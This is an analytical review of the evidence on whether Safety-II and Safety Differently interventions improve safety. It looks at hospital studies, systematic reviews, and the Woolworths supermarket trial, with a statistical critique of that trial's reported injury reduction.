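# Evidence on whether Safety-II interventions improve safety outcomes

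## Safety-I, Safety-II and what would count as evidence

Safety-II is an approach to managing safety in hospitals, air traffic control, factories and other hazardous workplaces. Its supporters define safety as having as many things as possible go right, and they pursue it by studying and supporting ordinary work. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, used the contrasting term Safety-I for the practice of keeping the number of accidents, incidents and near misses as low as possible. In this scheme, Safety-I includes investigating accidents and enforcing procedures. However, Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, denies that any industry ever worked in the mainly reactive way the label implies.

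The terms Safety-I and Safety-II come from resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s. Its researchers study how a system adjusts before, during and after a disturbance so that it keeps working under expected and unexpected conditions. Resilient health care is the branch that deals with hospitals and clinics. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) set out the distinction for air traffic management. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) made the case for it in health care, in a white paper also called *From Safety-I to Safety-II*.

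### The claim under test

Hollnagel and colleagues thought that improvement had been "glacially slow" since the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err is Human*, its report on medical error, in 2000. They blamed a model of accidents that hospitals had borrowed from older industries. Under that model, which they call "find and fix", investigators work back from an incident to the causes they hold responsible, then remove those causes or put barriers in the way. Root cause analysis, the best-known method of this kind, assumes that investigators can take a system apart into components and that each component either works or fails. Those assumptions fit a scanner fairly well, but Hollnagel and colleagues argue that they don't fit a ward full of people.

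Proponents of Safety-II start from the fact that work goes right far more often than it goes wrong. If something fails once in 10,000 times, nearly all the databases, investigators and reporting rules deal with that one failure and not the 9,999 successes. Harm in hospitals is far more common than that. Hollnagel and colleagues put it at a few percent of inpatients, and up to 10 percent on some counts, but success is still the usual result. Proponents also argue that working conditions never quite match the plan. Time, staff or information runs short, so people make approximate adjustments. These are usually good enough for the work to go well, but occasionally several combine badly and a patient comes to harm.

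If success and failure come from the same adjustments, investigators will see many more of those adjustments by studying ordinary work than by studying only failures, which give a small and unrepresentative sample. Hollnagel and colleagues add that frequent, small events are easier to understand and change than rare disasters. They conclude that organisations should choose what to learn from by how often it happens rather than how severe it is.

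In the 2017 talk *Health Care*, Hollnagel gave an example from blood sampling. About one sample tube in 2,000 holds the wrong patient's blood. An Australian report on these mix-ups listed causes such as labelling tubes away from the bedside and confusing patients with similar names, and it made 40 recommendations. Hollnagel complained that safety managers count the mix-ups but rarely know how often the task goes well, let alone how staff get the other 1,999 tubes right.

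These steps are not equally well supported. Counting shows that successes outnumber failures, but not that a success teaches as much as a failure. Unless successes and failures share causes, studying 1,999 correct tubes may reveal little about the wrong one. Even a true account of how work succeeds makes patients safer only if someone can turn it into a change that works, and the white paper reports no trial of such a change. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that most adverse events are simple enough to handle in familiar ways, and they proposed combining the two approaches.

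### Ordinary work in an emergency department

The claim about shared causes is easiest to see in an emergency department, which cannot control how many patients arrive. Most British emergency departments have a written escalation policy, which lists what to do when patients may soon outnumber the available staff and beds. In *Emergency Department Escalation in Theory and Practice*, Back, Ross and colleagues (2017) analysed 12 of these policies and the 92 actions in them. They then observed staff for 104 hours over 16 months at St Thomas' Hospital in London, whose emergency department saw more than 150,000 patients a year.

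The policies called for steps such as bringing in nurses and doctors from elsewhere in the hospital. On one occasion when help did come, the nurse in charge spent about half an hour placing the newcomers. Three of the nurses could not or would not give intravenous infusions, so an experienced nurse had to leave triage to give them. On some evenings the department met the trigger for escalation, but staff chose not to escalate because they expected a poor response.

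Informal adjustments often worked better. Once, the doctors in the area for serious cases held a quick standing review of all their patients, found that a third were ready to leave, and so avoided calling for outside help. Another adjustment was equally sensible but led to a late handover. A doctor from the team that assesses ambulance arrivals went to help the triage nurses with minor cases, and when an ambulance came in, nobody else on the team knew where the doctor was. Shifting staff towards a bottleneck was a normal part of running the department, and it produced both good and bad results.

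Resilience engineers describe the gap that Back and colleagues saw as one between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is what managers, designers and regulators believe happens or should happen, as set out in policies and protocols, while work-as-done is what people actually do. In a companion talk, Hollnagel (2017) cited a count of about 75 guidelines and policies that bear on emergency surgery for one broken hip, which helps explain why the two differ.

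The gap can also hide things that keep patients safe. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, describe an experienced secretary who, without being assigned the task, kept a personal checklist for patients on blood-thinning drugs before surgery. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the doctors to ask whether they intended it. Someone who investigates only after an accident may never learn of the checklist, and it may be abolished by mistake if a manager reorganises the office.

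*Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model* (Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues, 2022) reports 88.5 hours of observation on five wards of a London teaching hospital. The researchers recorded 365 instances in which demand exceeded capacity and could link 212 of them to an adaptation, such as a nurse borrowing a glucose meter from the next ward or a doctor writing notes on paper because the computer was down. These observations support the premise that staff adjust all the time, and the St Thomas' study shows that adjustments can help or harm. Neither team changed anything and measured the result, so neither study shows whether acting on knowledge of these adjustments helps patients.

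### From description to change

Supporters of Safety-II hold that an organisation adjusts well when it has four abilities. Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of resilience potential*, define them along these lines:

- **Respond:** act effectively and in time on what happens.
- **Monitor:** detect changes in working conditions, using indicators that mean something and that someone maintains.
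- **Learn:** draw lessons from experience, and check that they last.
- **Anticipate:** look ahead to future events, threats and opportunities.

Verhagen and colleagues illustrate all four with the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital monitors when it tracks admissions and staff sickness, and responds when it changes rotas or moves non-urgent services into the community. It anticipates when it forecasts how rising infections will affect its capacity. It learns when it reviews what succeeded in earlier waves and why, and plans for the next one.

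Chuang and colleagues turned the four abilities into a 38-question interview for emergency departments. It takes about two hours and yields a score that describes a department's capacity to cope. The questions cover topics such as which events a department prepares for and how it chooses events to learn from. The team did not set out to test whether departments with high scores harm fewer patients.

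The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a common tool for studying everyday work. An analyst maps the functions that make up a piece of work, notes how each one varies and depends on the others, and looks for places where the variations could combine to cause problems. FRAM describes work and is not an intervention. Verhagen and colleagues complain that it offers little guidance on how to use the description to control the work better.

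Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond 'find and fix'*, tried to bridge that gap at a London teaching hospital. In the emergency department, they found that individual clinicians often noticed a build-up of patients too late to prevent delays. The researchers proposed a live display combining patient numbers with staffing levels. On the unit for older people, where staff struggled to see how far each patient had got towards discharge, they proposed a shared progress display. They advised against a new protocol because none could cover all the variation they had seen. These are recognisably Safety-II interventions because they support people's adjustments and leave the rules alone. But the study only identified what to build, and Anderson and colleagues called the philosophy behind it "well articulated but untested".

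### Safety Differently

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed Safety Differently, a related, mostly industrial programme whose main target is bureaucracy. *Why minor accidents don't predict major ones*, an article in the safety trade publication SHP, presents it as a push against the growing burden of compliance. In *Just do it*, SHP's report of a talk, Dekker recalls people in the industry complaining of "rules coming out of our ears" and gives the programme's slogan, that people are the solution, not the problem.

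Safety Differently overlaps heavily with Safety-II. Both treat workers as a resource, and ISHN's *How to manage safety differently*, another trade article, puts the study of normal work at the centre of Dekker's programme and cites Hollnagel in support. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), a critique in the journal *Safety Science*, groups the two together as "New-View" safety. But a Safety-II project in a hospital tends to add something, such as a display or a meeting about work that went well, while a Safety Differently project typically removes rules and gives local staff more control. Evidence for one therefore does not automatically apply to the other. For example, if injuries hold steady after a company cuts half its safety rules, that is some evidence about those rules but little evidence about whether studying everyday work prevents harm.

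### Two ladders for judging a study

Researchers who evaluate these schemes measure very different outcomes and may report any of them as success. The table ranks these outcomes from weakest to strongest by how close they come to actual injury. As an example, suppose that a hospital built the emergency department display that Anderson and colleagues proposed.

| Outcome | What the hospital might find | What else could explain it |
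|---|---|---|
| Staff liked it | Nurses rate the display highly | It is new, or pleasant to use |
| Staff say it helped | Doctors report that they notice queues sooner | They remember the occasions when it worked |
| Survey scores of culture changed | The department's average on a safety questionnaire rises | Different people answered, or morale rose for another reason |
| Work processes changed | More patients go home or get a bed within four hours | Staff hurry patients through to meet the target |
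| Harm changed | Fewer patients deteriorate or die while waiting | Patients were less ill that year, or the fall was chance |

Safety culture means the beliefs and habits about safety that people in an organisation share. Researchers usually measure it with staff surveys, and some report part of it as "safety climate". A process measure records whether staff did the work in a certain way or within a certain time, whereas a harm outcome records injury, death or other damage.

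Improvement at one level of evidence does not guarantee improvement at the next. Back and colleagues cite growing evidence that long waits in emergency departments are associated with higher mortality, so the four-hour target has some connection with harm. But they also watched a senior doctor tell juniors to ignore the target and concentrate on care, which suggests that a department's performance against the target and its quality of care can improve independently. Leveson makes the same point about "going right" in general, noting that a chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more poison.

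Harm is the outcome patients care about, although Hollnagel objects that counting it measures only the lack of safety. It is also the hardest to measure well. At a rate of one failure per 10,000 patients, a department with 150,000 patients a year would expect 15 failures. A drop to ten the following year could easily be due to chance.

The second ladder ranks studies by what the researchers compare. At the bottom is the opinion survey, which asks people what they think of a change after it has been made and has no comparison. A before-and-after study measures the same department twice, but any difference could be due to something else that happened in between, such as a mild winter, the arrival of new senior staff, or a natural recovery from the bad spell that prompted the project.

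A controlled quasi-experiment adds a comparison group that did not get the intervention, and researchers subtract that group's change from the intervention group's. For example, if patients' falls drop from 6 to 4 per 1,000 bed-days on wards with a new scheme, and from 6 to 5 on similar wards without it, the estimated effect is (4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1, half of what the before-and-after figure suggests. The reliability of this estimate depends on how similar the wards are. Managers often choose which wards go first, or wards volunteer, and those with keen staff might have improved anyway.

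A randomised trial assigns the scheme by chance, so with enough participants, keen and reluctant people are spread about evenly between the groups. Because most of these schemes change how a whole team works, researchers generally have to randomise wards or hospitals instead of patients. A trial with four wards is therefore small, even if it includes thousands of patients.

A study can rank high for its design and low for the outcome it measures, or the reverse. Researchers may run a rigorous randomised trial but record only whether staff enjoyed the training day, which doesn't measure patient safety. Researchers who count deaths in one hospital before and after a new scheme may be unable to tell whether a fall was due to the scheme or to a mild winter.

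## What the systematic reviews found

In a systematic review, researchers look for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, which guards against hand-picking the evidence. The review that bears most directly on Safety-II interventions is *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, by a Norwegian team (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025). The team searched eight databases for practical tools that help health workers learn from success or from work-as-done. They screened 5,298 records, read 126 papers in full and included 22, which describe 16 tools.

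Five of the 22 papers explain a tool without testing it. The other 17 contain data, but researchers counted harm to patients in only one of them. Nine of the 17 come from the United Kingdom, three from the United States, and one each from France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden. All seven countries are high-income, and no paper comes from primary care.

### Sixteen tools

Six of the papers concern peer reporting, mostly through Learning from Excellence. In this scheme, staff file short reports about things their colleagues did well, and the colleagues receive them. A small team picks some of the reports and discusses them with the people involved to work out why the work went well and whether others could do the same.

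Another six papers cover debriefing, in which staff answer set questions about an event, such as what went right and what helped or hindered. In one Dutch hospital, surgeons spend 20 minutes of a regular meeting on current inpatients and 10 on severe adverse events, so they also discuss patients who did better than expected. Staff at an American children's hospital can record an unusual precaution in a patient's electronic file, where a coloured banner alerts the next person to open it. The alert's developers planned to measure patient harm, but Birkeli and colleagues list no results.

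Three papers propose using safety huddles, which are brief team meetings, to discuss work that went well. Only one of the papers reports a test. The test was of a Swedish scheme called Green Line, and most of its comparisons showed no change in safety culture.

Two teams applied Safety-II ideas to incident reports, which are the data Safety-I works from. Researchers in Yokohama used software to search the text of a hospital's reports for signs of good practice. Anderson and colleagues, in London, reread root cause analyses of "never events", serious incidents that the National Health Service (NHS) considers preventable. Even the best analyses earned little more than half the possible marks. The London team identified 144 mismatches in how the work was organised, and the original investigators had proposed no action for just under half of them. When a check had failed, investigators usually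 added an item to a checklist instead of asking whether the checklist was any good.

The remaining tools, including those that Anderson's and Sanford's teams used on London wards, rely on interviews, observation or comparisons between hospitals. Birkeli and colleagues warn that this work is slow and needs skilled researchers. Observation alone took between 60 and 104 hours, and one project added 15 interviews of 45 to 90 minutes each. A ward manager would find a study like that much harder to run than a reporting scheme.

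### What the researchers measured

The table sorts the 22 papers by type of tool and the 17 with data by the main result Birkeli and colleagues list for each.

| Type of tool | Papers | With data | Staff opinion | Culture survey | Insight into work | Clinical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reporting | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Debriefing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Huddles | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
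| Analysis of incident reports | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Interviews and observation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Comparisons and questions across hospitals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Opinion surveys generally produced high scores. In an early British study of Learning from Excellence, in a children's intensive care unit, 93 percent of respondents agreed that excellence reporting can improve morale, and 87 percent agreed that it can improve the quality of care. These answers show what respondents believed the scheme could do, not whether care changed. At a French children's hospital, every respondent agreed that the scheme had helped communication between professions, and 88 percent agreed that stress in emergencies had fallen. But none of the changes was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

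Staff can also approve of an intervention for reasons other than safety. The Dutch surgical team's new meeting was meant to prompt reflection. Of the team, 61 percent agreed that it made them reflect on their own decisions, but about 74 percent agreed that it helped them finish administrative work.

The largest group, eight papers, tested whether a tool could reveal how people work. In three British teaching hospitals, researchers questioned staff as they carried out each step of a blood transfusion. They asked about the most recent difficulty, how the person had handled it and how supportive the manager had been. Staff usually improvised because of short staffing, gaps in training or problems with technology. An Italian team compared 42 units across ten regions, identified seven high performers and attributed their success to communication, trust and shared goals. Hospitals could use findings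 like these, but the Italian team left open how the other units could learn from the best ones.

Only two teams, both British, reported a clinical result. Antibiotic use fell in one study and cardiac arrests fell in the other. Antibiotic use is a process measure, so cardiac arrests are the only harm outcome in the 17 papers.

Birkeli and colleagues also count as objective a result from the Yokohama study, in which 88 percent of incident reports concerned events with little or no effect on the patient. They suggest that staff may have made care safer by reporting good practice. The percentage can't show whether care became safer, because it depends on what people choose to report. If nurses on a ward report every near miss, most of their reports will describe harmless events, even if many patients are harmed.

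The reviewers judged quality with the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, a checklist with five criteria for each type of study. All five qualitative studies and four of the five quantitative ones scored well, but six of the seven mixed-methods studies fell short. The reviewers rated both clinical papers as high quality. Because the criteria depend on a study's design, however, a careful descriptive survey can score as well as a careful trial. Most of the 17 papers used descriptive designs, which cannot show that a Safety-II tool caused an improvement.

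### What the main review left out

Birkeli and colleagues excluded 26 papers because they dealt with positive deviance, appreciative inquiry (a structured conversation about what works best and how to have more of it) or the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. After reading a first batch of ten papers, the reviewers decided to leave out these methods because other systematic reviews already covered them. They also noted that positive deviance and appreciative inquiry are older than Safety-II.

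The decision removed more papers than the review kept. Leaving out the Functional Resonance Analysis Method matters little here, since it is not an intervention. The other two exclusions matter more, because both methods are ways of learning from success, and researchers have measured some patient outcomes after using them. The excluded methods also overlap with the included ones. Teams that run Learning from Excellence use appreciative inquiry to discuss the reports, and the Italian search for top-performing units looks much like positive deviance. The 17 papers therefore cover only part of the evidence on learning from success, and the review selected them partly by what their methods were called.

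The search ended in February 2023, so it missed later work, including an evaluation of Learning from Excellence among community health workers in Malawi and a controlled Norwegian study of the same scheme, *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Gørill Birkeli, who led both the review and the Norwegian study, had introduced a Learning from Excellence scheme before starting the review. The review team disclosed this as a possible source of bias, although the 2026 study found that the scheme had no effect on patient safety culture.

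### Reviews of resilience research

Other reviewers have surveyed the wider field of resilient health care, but they asked different questions. Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, examined how researchers define and study resilience and what they think strengthens it. Their search, which ran to April 2019, found 36 studies, made up of 20 journal articles and 16 book chapters. Of these, 29 used purely qualitative methods and seven used mixed methods.

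From these studies, Iflaifel and colleagues drew seven factors that seem to help health workers cope:

- teamwork
- practical experience on the job
- hearing different views of a patient's situation
- trade-offs between competing goals
- protocols and checklists
- the design of the system
- workarounds

The list contains both protocols and ways of getting round them, so it gives managers little guidance. It also comes mostly from observing and interviewing people in particular places, rather than from changing a factor and measuring the result. An Israeli team came closer than most by comparing how nurses handed over patients with the number of errors on the next shift, but this is a correlation, and the shifts with better handovers may have differed in other ways.

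Iflaifel and colleagues did not pool the results into an estimate of effect because the study designs varied too much. They called for researchers to design interventions around the seven factors and then measure whether those interventions work. They also pointed out a problem with counting successes: in one Norwegian study, an adjustment could count as a success for the hospital and still be a poor result for the patient. Anyone who wants more things to go right therefore has to specify whether they mean for the hospital, the patient or both.

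Haraldseid-Driftland, Dombestein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning tools used to translate resilience in healthcare into practice*, came closer to reviewing interventions. They searched two databases in May 2022 for tools that staff and managers could use themselves, and found six. Evaluators had assessed four of the tools by survey, with 9, 10, 107 and 151 respondents, and the other two through discussion or early testing. They mostly asked whether people liked the design, found the tool easy to use and valued it. The reviewers did not appraise the studies' quality, and they wrote that the small samples cast doubt on the findings.

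The 107 respondents had played *Resilience Challenge*, a computer game in which the player follows a patient through a hospital, acts as a nurse, doctor or administrator, and gets feedback on each decision. Players reported that it made them think about how their actions affected other parts of the hospital. However, most didn't understand what organisational resilience meant, and some complained that the game had "right" answers, which fits poorly with teaching people to adapt to circumstances. Participants in two of the other five evaluations also had trouble understanding the idea. If staff don't understand a tool's purpose, a null result may reflect poor teaching rather than a mistaken theory.

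Four of this review's six tools also appear in the 2025 review, including Green Line and the debriefing guide with ten respondents. The two teams largely agree because they read much of the same small literature, so this review provides less independent confirmation than it seems to.

Research on the pandemic added many observations of hospitals under strain. In *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19*, Ellis, Saba and colleagues (2023) set out to map what helped health systems keep going and the burden this placed on staff. That burden matters for any Safety-II evaluation, since a hospital may keep its services running because its nurses skip breaks and work extra shifts, which a count of successful operations would miss.

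Reviews outside health care have also tended to map the research. *Safety and reliability in aviation* (Muecklich, Sikora and colleagues, 2023) is a scoping review of research on resilience engineering alongside two rival theories of how hazardous organisations fail or stay safe. Scoping reviews describe the work in a field and do not normally estimate how well an intervention works.

Hospitals can also draw on related research on "high reliability organisations", which achieve good safety records in dangerous work. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a scoping review of this approach, covers ten studies published between 2016 and 2025, eight of them from the United States. Such studies should not be counted as evidence for Safety-II. *Interventions and measurements of highly reliable/resilient organization implementations*, an earlier review,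 includes a commitment to resilience among the five hallmarks of these organisations, but also a preoccupation with failure, which is close to the habit that Safety-II was meant to correct.

*The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II and Safety Differently, states that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether the ideas behind them are valid, and that nobody knows whether they reduce injuries. The first claim does not account for the two British hospital projects, which had appeared in journals by 2019. The second is harder to dispute, because neither Iflaifel's team nor Haraldseid-Driftland's estimated an effect on harm, and Birkeli's found only one study that measured it.

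### Why interviews look better than measurements

Results in this field also depend heavily on how researchers collect them. The best example comes from positive psychology interventions, which try to improve work by building on people's strengths. *Outcomes, mechanisms and contextual factors of positive psychology interventions for health workers* (Kletter, Harris and Brown, 2021) reviewed 29 studies of them. Twelve of the interventions used appreciative inquiry, and others used coaching, staff training or feedback on video. Only one was an excellence-reporting scheme, so the results apply to Learning from Excellence mainly by analogy.

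Kletter and colleagues sorted the results into 54 outcomes, such as well-being, staff turnover and confidence. Researchers had put numbers on 40 of these:

| Result for the 40 quantitative outcomes | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Significant improvement in every study that measured it | 7 |
| Significant improvement in some studies, no significant change in others | 7 |
| No significant change in any study | 25 |
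| No significant change, or a change for the worse | 1 |

Researchers assessed the other 14 outcomes only through interviews and similar methods. Twelve of those improved, one stayed the same and one got worse.

Birkeli and colleagues (2026) reported this contrast as 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes against 12 of 14 interview outcomes, and called the other 33 quantitative outcomes neutral. That is slightly too harsh, because 14 of the 40 (35 percent) improved significantly in at least one study, but this is still far below the 86 percent for interviews. They cite a review of appreciative inquiry that found the same pattern. They suggest that researchers or journals may favour positive results, or that the schemes may have real value that the surveys failed to detect.

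The scoring rules account for part of the gap. Kletter and colleagues called a quantitative outcome positive only if the improvement was statistically significant, but a qualitative one was positive if the study described an improvement. Small studies often fail the stricter test even when an intervention works. Suppose that a scheme raises the share of staff with good morale from 60 to 70 percent, and that 80 people answer the survey before it starts and another 80 answer afterwards. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

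√(0.6 × 0.4 / 80 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 80) = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which here means nearly 15 points. A true improvement of ten points would be significant only about a quarter of the time, yet several of the same staff might correctly tell an interviewer that morale was better.

If none of the interventions worked, and researchers tested each outcome once and reported every test, chance alone would produce about one significant improvement in 40. Seven is well above that, so the result is not simply a record of failure. Some of the excess could still come from selective reporting or weak designs, since Kletter and colleagues rated 19 of the 31 articles as low quality.

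The 7 of 40 and the 12 of 14 also cover different outcomes, because the 14 interview outcomes are those that nobody measured quantitatively. Interviewees spoke of confidence, celebration and feeling connected to others, while the quantitative researchers measured outcomes such as vacancy rates, anxiety and depression, which a few coaching sessions are less likely to change. For the five outcomes with both kinds of evidence, the methods agreed fairly well. Motivation, insight, and interaction and support all improved significantly in at least one quantitative study, and interviewees also reported improvements in them.

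Interviewers also tend to identify outcomes during the interviews. Survey researchers have to choose their questions beforehand and may then have to report that nothing changed. In an open interview, "celebration" becomes an outcome because someone mentions it, and people rarely mention what stayed the same. This would bias the tally of interview outcomes towards improvement even if everyone involved were honest and careful.

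The findings also depend on who responds. One evaluation of Learning from Excellence in NHS trusts recorded only positive experiences, but Birkeli and colleagues point out that its survey had a 27 percent response rate. Staff who found the scheme pointless may not have replied. Later interviewers in Norway, Britain and Malawi heard the complaint that people who never received a report could feel overlooked. Interviews can therefore pick up bad effects as well as good ones, if researchers reach people with complaints.

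Research on thank-you letters and other praise from patients shows a similar pattern. *Health service improvement using positive patient feedback*, a systematic scoping review, covers 68 papers, 51 of them qualitative. Most of the outcomes the papers describe are desirable, but only two papers tested an intervention.

Very little of this evidence concerns patients. Kletter and colleagues found no study that measured organisational performance, the outcome they most wanted to explain. A few teams measured care itself, mostly after appreciative inquiry, and the reviewers recorded no improvement in patient satisfaction scores, compliance with guidelines, cleanliness or infection control. One team in India tracked a harm outcome, infections among women after childbirth, and found no significant change.

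## The Woolworths trial of removing safety rules in 30 supermarkets

Few of the studies in those reviews counted injuries, and most had no comparison group. A trial in 30 Australian supermarkets counted injuries and had a comparison group. Researchers from the Safety Science Innovation Lab at Griffith University ran it with the supermarket chain Woolworths in and around Brisbane, Queensland, and collected data from September 2015 to October 2016. The trial tested Safety Differently, the programme of the lab's founder, Sidney Dekker, so its results are relevant to Safety-II only where the two approaches overlap. Michelle Oberg led the research for a PhD, with Dekker as principal supervisor. *The Woolworths Project*, Oberg's report for the company, sets out the design and results.

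Oberg traces the trial to a talk in which Dekker asked safety staff and managers why, if nobody comes to work to get hurt and the managers are competent, they didn't drop the rules and let people do their jobs. A member of Woolworths' national safety team replied that the company could try it. Woolworths had reason to be interested, because its injury figures had not improved in five years and had begun to get worse, and staff used the phrase "launch and leave" for safety programmes that the company introduced and never evaluated.

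### Three groups of ten stores

After a pilot in seven stores, the researchers divided 30 stores into three groups of ten. The control stores carried on as before. The second group, here called the rule-removal stores, could drop every safety procedure that state or federal law did not require, and their managers took charge of safety. Head office and the researchers were meant to leave these stores alone, on the theory that people in a store are best placed to spot its hazards. The third group, the workshop stores, had the same freedom, but their leadership teams also attended Safety Differently workshops and took part in a change management programme, which gave them organised support for adopting a new way of working.

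| | Control stores | Rule-removal stores | Workshop stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures the law does not require | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Who runs safety | Head office safety team | Store manager | Store leadership team |
| Safety Differently workshops | None | None | Three per store |
| Change management programme | No | No | Yes |
| Surveys, emails and observations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

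No store had the workshops while keeping its rules. The trial can therefore show what happens when a store drops its rules, with or without workshops, but not whether workshops alone would have done just as well.

The researchers collected 546 surveys, 550 emails, 270 observations of staff at work, and Woolworths' incident records for the year before the trial and the year of the trial. They emailed each store manager a question every week for eight months, roughly 1,050 questions in total, so if the 550 emails are replies, managers answered about half. The survey went out twice, halfway through and at the end, and the 546 responses average about nine per store each time. Oberg does not say what share of the staff this was.

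Oberg also does not say how the researchers assigned stores to groups. Dekker called the project a "randomized controlled trial" in promotional text reproduced in *Safety Differently*, a blog post about a film of that name, but Oberg's report calls it only a "controlled trial". The list of stores suggests that assignment was related to location. Most of the workshop stores are on Brisbane's outer southern and south-western edge, while the rule-removal stores are mostly nearer the centre or to the west. Three pairs of stores share a place name (Calamvale, Sunnybank and Browns Plains), and both stores in each pair were in the same group. Random assignment of the 30 stores would produce this only about 3 percent of the time. Because this pattern was spotted after the fact, it suggests but does not prove that assignment was not random.

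Assigning stores by district would have helped keep neighbouring managers from copying one another. But any other change in the outer suburbs that year, such as a new area manager or a rival shop that took some customers, could then look like an effect of the workshops.

### What changed in the stores

The most visible change was to the "safety pack", a document that head office sent to every store each month. It contained checklists for each department, activities such as team talks, and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Staff in all three groups thought it was a poor way to promote safety, and some felt safe merely because they had ticked the boxes. One manager wrote, "Filling out the safety pack does not improve the safety result." The 20 stores with the new freedom could choose which parts of the pack to keep, if any, and 19 stopped using it.

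So the stores did act on the idea. The survey results are harder to interpret:

- **Leadership:** staff in the rule-removal and workshop stores rated their managers higher than control staff did at empowering people and building their skills and confidence.
- **Compliance:** the control stores rated their focus on compliance and procedures significantly higher than the other two groups did.
- **Control over safety:** staff in the workshop stores rated their own control significantly higher than staff in either of the other groups.

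The last of these uses a psychological measure called locus of control. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends largely on what they do, while people with an external locus attribute it to luck or other people. At the first workshop, participants said things like "it is out of our control". Nine months later, according to Oberg, they thought time was the only factor they could not control, and they were quick to suggest ways of managing that too.

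This is what the workshops set out to teach, so participants may have learned which answers the researchers hoped for. The survey comparison is better because it includes stores without workshops, but it has no baseline, since the researchers gave the first survey halfway through the trial, after the stores had dropped their rules. If staff in the workshop stores felt more in control from the start, the survey would show the same difference. The compliance result shows little more than that the stores followed the plan, because stores without a safety pack have less to comply with.

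Colleagues in one store also tend to give similar answers, because they have the same manager. About 91 people per group answered each round. If a tenth of the variation in answers was between stores, those 91 answers would carry about as much information as 50 from unconnected people. Ignoring this would make differences look more certain than they were, and Oberg does not say whether the researchers allowed for it.

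### Fewer lost-time injuries in the workshop stores

The main result is about lost-time injuries, which are work injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Oberg reports a significant reduction in the workshop stores (p = .03, d = 0.86) but mentions no reduction in the rule-removal stores. The text doesn't give the number of injuries, but the scale on the chart runs only from 0 to 3. If the chart shows averages per store, the ten workshop stores had fewer than 30 lost-time injuries a year between them, and a few more or fewer would change the result.

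Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual stores vary around their average. If the standard deviation were 1.2 injuries a year, a d of 0.86 would mean about one injury fewer per store a year. By convention, researchers call a d above 0.8 large, and Oberg wrote that 0.86 suggested "high practical significance".

A p-value of .03 means that if the programme had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, which is below the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The p-value does not mean there is a 97 percent chance that the workshops worked.

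Oberg does not name the statistical test the researchers used. The choice matters because the p-value depends on what they compared with what, as well as on d and the number of stores. A standard t-test multiplies d by a factor that grows with the number of stores to give a statistic called t, and a larger t means a smaller p-value. The figures below are recalculations from d = 0.86, not Oberg's own.

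| Possible comparison | Calculation of t | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop stores with control stores | 0.86 × √(10 × 10 / 20) | 1.92 | about .07 |
| Workshop stores with all 20 others | 0.86 × √(10 × 20 / 30) | 2.22 | about .035 |
| Workshop stores before and after | 0.86 × √10 | 2.72 | about .02 |

The first comparison, between the workshop stores and the control stores, is the one a controlled trial is designed to make, and it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, which means the workshop stores could have done anything from slightly worse to much better than the control stores. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would halve the p-value to about .035. That is close to the reported figure, but researchers normally use a one-sided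 test only if they said in advance that they would.

The second comparison also comes close to .03. It would group the control stores with stores that had dropped their rules, which makes it hard to say what the workshop stores were better than.

The third matches Oberg's description fairly well, since the researchers compared each group's injuries in the year before the trial with those in the trial year. The simple version gives .02 rather than .03, but d has more than one definition for before-and-after data, and another would give exactly .03 if stores' injury counts in the two years were moderately correlated. If this was the test, the significant result comes from a before-and-after study of ten stores and doesn't use the control group.

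A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the two falls differ significantly. Suppose injuries per store fell from 2.5 to 1.5 in the workshop stores and from 2.5 to 1.8 in the control stores. The first fall might be significant and the second not, yet the estimated effect of the programme would be only 0.3 injuries per store. Oberg could resolve the question by publishing the change in each group with its margin of error.

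The number of tests is also unclear. The researchers examined accidents and incidents in three groups, and Oberg gives a statistical result for one kind of injury in one group. If they ran one test per group, a simple correction would multiply the p-value by three, giving .09. If they also tested other kinds of incident, the correction would be larger. Oberg mentions no plan published before the trial that named lost-time injuries as the main outcome. Such a plan would have removed this doubt.

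### What the result says about dropping rules

Sidney Dekker offers the half-hour film online as "a story of hope". In the promotional text, he writes that Woolworths took everything related to safety out of a group of stores and told the managers "don't hurt anyone", and that "injuries went down". His account suggests that removing the rules made the stores safer. In Oberg's report, however, injuries fell in the stores that also had three workshops and a change programme. The report does not show a reduction in the stores that came closest to Dekker's description.

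Twenty stores gave up a large amount of safety paperwork, and Oberg reports no rise in injuries. A finding of no harm would be useful even without any improvement in safety, because dropping the rules saves the time staff spent on the safety pack. But a trial with ten stores per group could easily miss a rise. If dropping the rules had increased injuries by d = 0.86, a standard comparison of the rule-removal stores with the control stores would have detected it only about 44 percent of the time.

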